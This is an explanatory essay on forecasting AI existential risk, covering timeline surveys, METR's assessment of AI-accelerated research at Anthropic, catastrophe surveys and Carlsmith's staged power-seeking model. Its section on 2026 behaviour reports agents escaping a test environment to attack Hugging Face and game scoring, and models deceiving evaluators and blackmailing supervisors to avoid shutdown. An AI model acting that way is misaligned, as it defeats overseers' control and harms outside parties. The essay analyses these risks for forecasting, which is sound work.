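If Christiano was right about the 1%, the serial effect is a minor consideration in judging growth, but it isn't necessarily zero or in the other direction. His case for growth rested on a separate argument. Growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, such as improving education, science and government. It speeds up wars, accidents and the exhaustion of resources less, because they depend partly on things that growth doesn't affect. A faster-growing world should therefore reach any given level of technology after fewer wars and with better-educated people in charge. Asked for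 a concrete case, Christiano imagined someone correctly choosing to wait rather than run an AI system.

Yudkowsky didn't see how growth would produce that decision. He thought the person would face it with about the same scientific knowledge, but after fewer years of thought and with less time for concern about AI to spread. He also expected powerful people to behave far more stupidly than Christiano did, and cited history as evidence. Another commenter, jefftk, asked whether this was hindsight. Part of the disagreement was about the speed of takeoff. Christiano thought an intelligence explosion inside a single project was unlikely, though he said better education and debate would help even then. Nobody in the exchange measured any of these effects. Christiano's argument is broader and depends on fewer details about AI, so it is the safer guide to economic growth in general, but it has little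 bearing on money spent directly on building more capable systems.

### More people, or more work per person

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, accepted all of Yudkowsky's assumptions but thought he had the direction of the effect wrong. If the economy grows without much population growth, the number of researchers need not change. Better tools and less time lost to chores let each researcher get more done in a career before a newcomer has to take over and learn the subject from the start. The work becomes less parallel, which should help whichever field depends more on long chains of thought.

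The earlier example can show both views if the rise in capability effort, from one unit a year to four, can come from extra people, higher output per person, or both. Suppose that extra people do nothing for alignment, while higher output per person speeds it up in proportion.

| Source of the fourfold increase | Capability takes | Alignment takes |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as many people | 10 years | 20 years |
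| Twice as many people, each doing twice as much | 10 years | 10 years |
| The same people, each doing four times as much | 10 years | 5 years |

Christiano sided with Grace on this point. In Yudkowsky's thread, he distinguished between having many people work at the same time and splitting the project among many people. Growth hardly changes how many people work on AI at once, so it is roughly neutral if the first is what hurts alignment. If the second is what hurts alignment, growth helps, because each person does a larger share of the project. He thought Yudkowsky would be right only if alignment were several times more sensitive to the first than to the second.

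The last row of the table is too optimistic, though, if the slow part of alignment is thinking. Better software and fewer errands give a mathematician more hours for a hard problem, but they may not make ideas come four times as fast. When a boom in AI draws people in from other fields, the first row is closer to what happens. Grace's reply works well against a claim about ordinary economic growth, but much less well against one about a sudden rush of money and staff into AI.

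### Slowing everything at once

The commenter mwengler raised a simpler objection, that a slower economy delays both outcomes and makes neither more likely to come first if the proportions of different kinds of work stay the same. This is the second row of the table of rates, where the chance of success stays at 33% with no pause. The point is correct, but Yudkowsky argued that the slowdown would be uneven, because a poorer world would build AI more slowly while the few people working on alignment would think at nearly their usual speed.

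Even a uniform change in speed can matter, because the two-date model leaves out every danger except the steps finishing in the wrong order. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons to think that speeding up all sectors equally lowers the chance that a man-made catastrophe ever happens, although it may raise the risk per year in the short run. People spend less time at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones, and a richer society is willing to give up more for safety. Forethought also warns that a long wait for superintelligence could add risk, for example if early AI makes engineered pandemics more likely before anyone has good defences. These arguments weaken the case for slowing everything, but not the case for modestly slowing capability alone while alignment catches up.

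### When to do the safety work

If part of alignment is serial, somebody has to start early. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord weighed this against reasons to wait. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.) His main reason for waiting was that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see its form, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may find that the real problem lay in another part of AI, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

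Ord gave four reasons to act sooner. A change of direction saves more effort the earlier it comes. People and organisations that improve their skills early have longer to use them. Early work can also create more workers, and he thought one hour spent building a movement might yield a hundred hours of labour later. Finally, some work has serial depth, meaning that its steps must be done in order. He compared this to a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next.

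He was least certain about serial depth. Examples from business suggested that it mattered over a couple of years at most, and he didn't know how far ahead AI safety research would need to begin. His view differs greatly from Yudkowsky's. If only two of the 20 years of alignment work in the invented example are serial, and money can speed up the other 18, the order in which the steps finish switches at 11 units of effort a year instead of two.

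At the time, a survey of 174 experts gave 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and 2050 among leading researchers. With 25 to 35 years to go, Ord thought specific safety research might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He offered both figures as plausible guesses and didn't derive them from a model. So he recommended a decade of mostly preparatory work, with some direct research to find out whether the risk was real and to give the field academic standing.

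Readers of the Global Priorities Project version argued for doing more of the research straight away. One wrote that a movement needs actual work to attract people who want to do it, that researchers learn things from trying that they couldn't learn from planning, and that a movement saving its effort for later might fall apart first. Another argued that when a field is about to grow, early researchers do a larger share of the total. A third replied that this share can be misleading, because if early researchers take the easiest problems, they leave harder ones for everyone else, and the two effects should cancel. The two effects don't cancel if the field grows because of the work already done in it, since early results then also bring later ones forward.

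By 2026 the deadline was much closer, and Ord's advice in *Broad Timelines* had changed accordingly. He now thinks the people already working on AI risk may put too little into projects that need five years or more to produce results. For example, a book takes about five years to have real influence, so a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first still leaves it with 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guesses that if a project taking five to ten years would otherwise be someone's best option, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI arriving early. But fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, which gives direct work extra value today. In some cases, he thinks this matters more than the risk that a slow project finishes too late.

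## What current evidence says about each step

Evidence about when advanced AI will be built grew quickly in 2026, and some of it now comes from inside the companies that build AI systems. Forecasters have less evidence about alignment, mainly opinion surveys and the behaviour of AI systems much weaker than the advanced AI they are trying to predict.

### From a date to a probability

Forecasters usually give a date, such as "median 2050", but J depends on the chance that somebody builds the system by a chosen date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how to convert one into the other. In April and May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they would expect this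 if it happened. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which was given an 80% chance, so the probability attached to each date must be multiplied by 0.8. The chance of AGI is then about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Reading "median 2050" as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 overstates the forecast by ten percentage points. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, but their median year was 2047, so they reach 40% three years earlier.

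The 40% is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose three experts put the chance that AGI ever arrives at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it ever does, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The medians are 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.40. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 0.18, 0.40 and 0.27, and the median of those is 0.27.

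The panel also predicted what its members would agree on, which isn't quite the same as predicting what will happen. Readers commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the same panel, discussed an error of this kind in an earlier question, and the institute revised its report.

### What exactly arrives in 2050?

The institute used a strict definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

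AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they gave 2042 as the year the chance reaches 50%. This should be the harder milestone, since "every task" includes physical work, yet the date is earlier. When asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, the researchers gave 2098. The survey's organisers don't know why the two dates are 56 years apart. A forecaster could therefore use the same survey to support an even chance by 2042 or by 2098.

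AI Impacts collected these results in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Only about 10% of the researchers it invited replied, and it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it used to find researchers. The forecast date has moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in this one.

Under a looser definition of AGI, many researchers think it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those who answered, 22% said it exists and another 44% expected it within five years. Only 6% said the same of superintelligence.

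None of these milestones is C, a system powerful enough to drive its own further improvement. AI could become excellent at AI research while still being bad at law and hospital management, so C could come before the institute's AGI. In an intelligence fizzle, C would never come. Cybernews did ask about AI that improves itself with little human help. About a quarter of its respondents thought such AI already exists, and 35% thought it was three to 25 years away.

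The forecasts closest to C come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that two of its researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. By November, Kokotajlo expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

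The institute's panel may be underestimating how fast AI will progress, at least in the near future. It also forecast the longest software task, measured in human expert time, that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. But one benchmark covers much less than every office job, so this result is a much better reason to doubt the panel's forecasts for 2027 than its forecast for 2050.

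### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the most direct evidence on this question in November 2026. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main conclusion: Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason, and estimated that the company's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

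Much of the public evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic combines these scores into a single index, and Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that its models' scores on the index began rising about twice as fast around October 2025 (best estimate 1.9 times, 95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Three of the models are more capable than any Anthropic has released, and including them makes a real difference to the estimate. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump and no lasting change of pace.

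Anthropic's staff reported a far bigger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. A large gain for individuals can also become a small one for the company. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast, and only 2.2 times as fast even if that 55% took no time at all.

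There are good reasons for caution about the doubling. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. AI also can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply that publishing the details could show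 other developers how to go faster.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's own study, also from November, had richer data and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. OpenAI's staff still found AI valuable, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. Until someone explains why the two companies' results differ, the doubling is evidence about Anthropic's index, not the whole field.

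Anthropic's position has also changed within a few months. Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress in the company's safety policy. The threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect capability gains at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

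On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. The filing is therefore a forecast from the people with the most data, which is useful but weaker evidence than a measurement.

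### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

For P(C), the size of the present speed-up matters less than whether it compounds. Suppose one unit of progress takes 12 months. Each unit makes research faster, but it also uses up the easier discoveries, so the next unit takes more work. If, on balance, each unit takes half as long as the one before, the units take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and any number of them fits into two years. If each takes 80% as long, they all fit into five years. If the extra difficulty exactly cancels the gain in speed, every unit takes 12 months, and if it exceeds the gain, progress slows down.

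This is Yudkowsky's k in another form. A one-off boost from good coding tools would produce the same bend in Anthropic's graph as the start of an explosion, so we can't distinguish the two from a single bend. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. She calls that extrapolation naive, and Mother Jones quotes her asking for much more and much better evidence. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its researchers had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times.

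Ord thinks AI self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. In Wiblin's summary, Ord's view depends largely on whether AI progress comes mostly from testing small changes or requires rare new ideas on the scale of the original proposal to build AI from neural networks. Today's models may be able to make and test small changes, but they have not yet shown that they can come up with ideas of that kind.

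Even without compounding, a lasting doubling would greatly change the forecasts. The institute's median of 2050 is 24 years after its survey. If those were 24 years of work at the old pace, a constant doubling would bring the date forward to 2038, and the chance of AGI by then would be 40% instead of just under 20%. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would put the date between about 2034 and 2044. This calculation assumes the whole field moves at Anthropic's new pace and the panel expected no acceleration. Some panel members surely did, so the true shift should be smaller.

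### What surveys of catastrophe ask

The AI Impacts question covers more than extinction, though people often cite AI researchers as giving a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 wording, which asked for the probability that "future AI advances" cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Respondents don't have to assume that anyone builds a superhuman system, and there is no deadline. In the December 2024 survey, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%. A quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%.

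The question isn't conditional on C, so it doesn't measure the chance of failure if somebody builds the system. If only such a system could cause the catastrophe, we can get that chance by dividing a respondent's answer by their P(C). An answer of 10% with a P(C) of 0.8 implies a 12.5% chance of catastrophe if the system is built. With a P(C) of 0.4, the same answer implies 25%.

People often add the condition when they repeat the figure. On a programme covered in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI gave the median view as about a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". His wording adds the condition and leaves out disempowerment. Adding the condition changes the estimate little for someone who thinks the system is almost certain to be built, but leaving out disempowerment could change it a lot.

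Other questions in the same series come closer to measuring P(A|C). Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that for some of them, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted.

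The median answer to the unconditional question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Greater confidence that somebody will build the system could explain the whole increase only if researchers in 2023 put the chance of that at one half or less. They may have become more worried about what happens after it is built. But the mean rose only from 16% to 18%, so much of the increase in the median could come from people moving from one round number to another.

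Estimates that sound alike in headlines can also differ in which outcome they cover, by what date and under what conditions. The table compares the AI Impacts median with figures from the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Estimate |
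|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | None | 10% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | None | Over 10% |
| More than 270 experts (MIT AI Risk Initiative) | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | No further safeguards | 10% |
| Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control | 2050 | None | 60–80% |

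A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk, and the three professors were the most pessimistic. Others thought it was low, and some said nobody knows enough to give a figure.

None of these estimates measures 1 − P(A|C), because they include catastrophes that people cause by misusing aligned systems and leave out misaligned systems that do little harm. The first difference makes the estimates too high and the second makes them too low, and the surveys don't show which effect is larger.

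Estimates also depend on who gives them. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average answer to a similar question was about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in a series of interviews, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also put the chance of extinction at about 50%. The interviewers found people through their own contacts and admit that the sample isn't representative.

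By contrast, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that most are not concerned. Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about misinformation. The surveys are good evidence that many researchers take failure seriously, but they don't show whether P(A|C) is nearer 0.6 or 0.95.

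### How AI systems behaved in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored so they could game it.

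This is evidence that developers cannot yet give capable systems the aims they intend. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skills, but the agents pursued the score by unauthorised means. It also shows that a large group of agents can cooperate in something harmful, but not that they wanted power or would have resisted correction for its own sake. TVW reports that models in controlled simulations have tried to deceive evaluators and to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. Those cases look more like the resistance Yudkowsky worried about, but the researchers had built the situations.

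Developers' own ratings are more reassuring. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its July models to be low, and METR agreed. But in May, METR (2026) did not think an earlier Anthropic risk report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size, questions and framing. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of the November assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the work and declined it.

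A low risk rating is weaker evidence about P(A|C) than it seems, though. A model can be low-risk because it has good aims or because it can't do much damage, and only the first reason would still hold once the model became far more powerful.

### Whether today's behaviour predicts tomorrow's

Those who see the July attack as a warning can point out that developers still train models largely by rewarding measured success. If that teaches a model to care about the score, a more capable model will find more ways to raise it, including ways its developers haven't thought of. Scher thinks a superintelligent system built with current methods and understanding would go catastrophically wrong.

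An optimist can answer that the attack came to light, outsiders investigated it, and developers now have a real failure to learn from while the damage is still limited. On this view, each new generation of systems gives engineers better information about the next. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover and worries more about a few companies or governments controlling everyone's information.

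Both arguments assume that current behaviour carries over to stronger systems to some degree. There is a serious case that good behaviour carries over less well than bad behaviour, because a stronger system may recognise when people are testing it and behave well only for that reason. Ord sees a mild version of this in ordinary use. He thinks models have become better at avoiding mistakes that users can detect, so their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to disprove rather than more accurate. People can also read the reasoning that current models write out before they answer, which Ord considers an extraordinary and unexpected advantage. If developers give that up for more capability, today's models will be a poor guide to systems whose reasoning nobody can follow.

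Much of the disagreement about the July attack is about how likely such an incident would be even if alignment eventually succeeds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that the eventual system will be aligned. If it is going to be misaligned, an incident like the one in July had a 90% chance of happening by now. If it is going to be aligned, the incident still had a 60% chance, because early systems would often misbehave either way. The forecaster should then lower the chance of alignment to 40%. If the 60% were 30%, the chance of alignment would fall to 25%.

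The bad behaviour is therefore real evidence against a very high P(A|C), though not nearly enough to show that P(A|C) is close to zero.

### If somebody almost certainly builds it

The institute's figures give a P(C) of about 0.4 by 2050, so J by that date can't exceed 0.4 no matter how well alignment goes. With a later deadline, or if the speed-up at Anthropic continues and spreads, P(C) could come close to 1, and J would then depend almost entirely on P(A|C).

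Suppose P(C) is 0.95 and P(A|C) is 0.5, which makes J 0.475. Making it certain that somebody builds the system would add only 2.5 percentage points to J, while raising P(A|C) to 0.6 would add 9.5. Almost all the uncertainty in J also comes from alignment. If P(A|C) could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9, J could be anywhere between 0.19 and 0.86.

The capability date matters even when P(C) is 1, because it affects how much time there is for alignment. In the earlier model with constant yearly rates and no pause, doubling only the capability rate lowers the chance that the method is ready in time from 33% to 20%, while doubling both rates keeps it at 33%. METR's doubling is for capabilities on well-defined tasks, so we can't use it to determine which case we are in.

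## Dividing the outcome into stages

The surveys don't measure P(A|C), and it is hard to estimate directly. Some forecasters therefore split the route to disaster into stages, estimate the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated a chance of about 5% that by 2070 AI systems will permanently take power from humanity and so destroy its potential.

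### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith focuses on what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

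| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
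| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility comes from Carlsmith's own view of AI progress, and he invites readers to replace it with theirs. He expects strong incentives to build AI that can plan and has an accurate picture of the world, because these abilities help with many tasks people want AI to do. But he leaves a 20% chance that collections of specialised systems could do the work instead.

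He finds it much harder to judge how difficult alignment is. He thinks full alignment would be very difficult because developers choose systems by their measured behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding what the systems aim at. But training hard against visible power-seeking might remove a lot of it, and ordinary tests should reveal many problems in advance. A system could pass those tests by deceiving its developers, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody noticed the deception.

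Carlsmith thinks that if misaligned systems are easier to build than aligned ones and still look attractive, the least careful developers will start using them and put pressure on everyone else. He expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to react. Even a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than humanity losing control, so he gives only a 40% chance that damage on that scale would lead to such a loss.

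Carlsmith's 5% is a chance of failure, but the remaining 95% is not J, because about 48 points are worlds where APS systems aren't feasible or nobody has much reason to build them. The other 47 include worlds where people build misaligned systems but contain them. The probabilities of his last four premises multiply to about 10%, which is the part of his estimate closest in meaning to 1 − P(A|C).

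The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because Carlsmith added a note in May 2022 that his figure had risen to more than 10%. Expecting AI to arrive sooner can't explain the whole increase. Even certainty that APS systems will be feasible would raise the product only to 7.9%, and he had allowed just another percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit his premises.

Events have also changed the inputs. Companies already run thousands of AI agents, so strong incentives to build systems that plan look nearly certain. The July attack on Hugging Face is the sort of warning Carlsmith expected, but we can't judge from it how well people will respond to larger ones.

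### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve people reviewed the report and gave their own probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and between about 1% and 40% when he assigned low or high probabilities to every premise.

With a spread this wide, the stages are useful mostly because they show where people disagree. Two reviewers arrived at about 2% for opposite reasons. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance of trillion-dollar damage if the earlier premises held. An anonymous reviewer gave 90% for feasibility and 10% for the damage. If both became certain that APS systems would be feasible by then, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17%, and the anonymous reviewer's to only 2.5%.

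Modest differences at each stage can also multiply into a large difference in the total. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, gave the same figures as Carlsmith for feasibility and for whether losing power would be a catastrophe. For the four premises in between, he gave 90%, 75%, 90% and 80%, where Carlsmith had 80%, 40%, 65% and 40%. Each is at most twice Carlsmith's figure, but Lifland's total of 30% is almost six times as high.

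### The multiple stage fallacy

Some critics think this method produces low numbers almost automatically. Their objection goes back to the 2013 thread on economic growth, where Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's five conditions that he was worried about an "unpacking fallacy". He said he could make a moon landing look impossible by listing things that supposedly had to happen first. Some items would turn out to be unnecessary, and the list would leave out other ways of reaching the moon.

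Yudkowsky later gave the mistake its present name in *the multiple stage fallacy*. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. The Arbital reference site's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Trump had passed four of the six stages by late March. On Silver's figures, Trump then had at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

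Silver's 2% wasn't necessarily a bad forecast. The *multiple stage fallacy* entry accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in August. His more likely mistake was in the last two stages. If Trump gets through four rounds, he is probably a much stronger candidate than Silver thought, so the remaining rounds should look easier as well. (The markets had also seen the early primaries, so we can't blame the whole difference on Silver's reasoning.)

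The name covers several mistakes. One is treating a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Carlsmith notes that people might deploy a misaligned system by accident even if it didn't look attractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. The product of his stage probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the risk he describes. In a discussion with critics, he said he didn't think such routes made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

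**Forgetting to update** on the earlier stages can distort the result much more. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two theories of how AI will develop. On the pessimistic theory, each of six stages has a 90% chance of happening, and on the optimistic one, each has a 30% chance. (These figures are invented.) The first stage then has a 60% chance. If the forecaster uses 60% for every stage, the product is just under 5%. But each stage that happens is evidence for the pessimistic theory, so the correct figure rises to almost 90% by the sixth stage, and the chance of all six is 27%.

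People also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%. Someone who never gives any stage more than 80% can't give an outcome split into ten stages more than 11%, no matter how likely it is.

Multiplying the stages' probabilities is still valid, because the chain rule holds for any number of stages. One commenter jokingly called the belief that it doesn't a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". The errors are in the inputs, and a forecaster can fix them by dropping stages that aren't required, adding routes that bypass stages, and imagining in detail a world where the earlier stages have already happened.

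Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* draws on his own experience to defend the method. He had used it to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. He wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he chose the probability at which he would sign up. His estimate came out below that threshold. Kaufman thinks that when people have little to go on, working through the steps helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do.

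Estimating the outcome without splitting it into stages also has risks. Carlsmith points out that a single overall guess can hide how many things would have to happen. A commenter on his report with experience in geopolitical forecasting added that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that going through the steps often corrects this.

A sensible check is to redo the estimate with fewer stages. Carlsmith did this with three: 65% that APS systems become feasible, 35% that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones, and 20% that misaligned systems then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. He didn't consider this strong confirmation because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

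### Did the reviewers fail to update?

The forgotten update is hard to detect in one person's figures, but someone later looked for signs of it in the reviewers' answers. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six stages, reviewers who gave a higher probability to one stage also tended to give a higher probability to the other. If a coin toss decided the direction of each correlation, the chance of at least 13 positive ones would be only 0.4%.

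That 0.4% means very little, as the person who calculated it said. The 15 pairs come from the same six sets of answers, so they aren't independent, and there were only about a dozen reviewers. The analysis also left out one reviewer and had to fill in some figures for another, Nate Soares of MIRI, who had used Carlsmith's three-stage version. Each of his 95% answers was spread evenly over the premises that answer replaced. This made one of the most pessimistic reviewers uniformly pessimistic, which raises the correlations.

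Even a much larger sample would show only that people who are pessimistic about one stage tend to be pessimistic about the others. A general belief might affect all their answers, such as that incentives usually outweigh caution or that technology advances in sudden jumps. Each reviewer could still have updated perfectly given their own beliefs.

The correlations matter more to someone who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. If the early stages happen, that person should put more trust in the reviewers who expected them, and those reviewers mostly expect the later stages too. This is the same update as in the example of the two theories, and it is easy to miss because it requires moving towards a view you don't hold and may not fully understand.

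### Stages towards disaster or towards safety

A forecaster who gives 80% to each of five stages gets a 33% chance that all five happen. That is the chance of catastrophe if the stages lead to catastrophe, but if they are things that must go right, it is the chance of safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 67%. Both calculations are valid, but if the forecaster uses "80%" just to mean "quite likely", listing requirements for safety instead of steps to catastrophe doubles the estimated risk.

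Forecasters call a risk model conjunctive if disaster requires several conditions together, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that real disasters can mix the two, for example when either two conditions together or a third alone would cause disaster. If five things must all go right, and each step that people reach has a 20% chance of failing, the model of disaster is disjunctive because any one failure is enough.

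Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thinks the disjunctive model fits AI much better. He put his own figures into Carlsmith's three-stage version, giving 85% for feasibility, 95% for alignment being the much harder option and 95% for catastrophe, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was probably too low, partly because of the multiple stage fallacy and partly because catastrophe could come by routes outside the three stages.

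His total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. They disagree most about whether people could still stop misaligned systems after deploying them, and his figure for catastrophe at that stage is almost five times as high. His figure for the difficulty of alignment is 2.7 times as high, and his figure for feasibility is only 1.3 times as high, so timing explains little of the difference.

Soares expects that a system that reasons well enough could kill everyone, perhaps by designing tiny self-copying machines. He thinks such abilities arrive suddenly, because a design that is 90% finished may be useless. Carlsmith replied that technologies usually start crude and improve, as aeroplanes did, though he found it plausible that a much larger model could be far more able than the one before it. If Carlsmith is right, people should see dangerous but beatable systems first.

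In 2022 Soares made the disjunctive case more fully, arguing that a good outcome needs many things to go right and that failing at any of them could be enough for disaster. One reader objected that he gave little argument for why these things must go right. The objection is fair, because a long list of requirements for safety can mislead in the same ways as a long list of steps to disaster. Some of the listed requirements may not be necessary, and there may be other ways to reach safety.

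The requirements may also be correlated. If one cause, such as competent government, largely determines whether all five of the 80% conditions hold, the chance that they all hold could be close to 80%, which would put the chance of disaster nearer 20% than 67%. Ignoring this correlation makes disaster look too unlikely in models like Carlsmith's and too likely in models like Soares's.

J is also a product of the probabilities of things that must go right, so these habits would tend to make it too low. The effect is usually smaller with only two factors, but it can still be large, as in the example of the easy and hard worlds.

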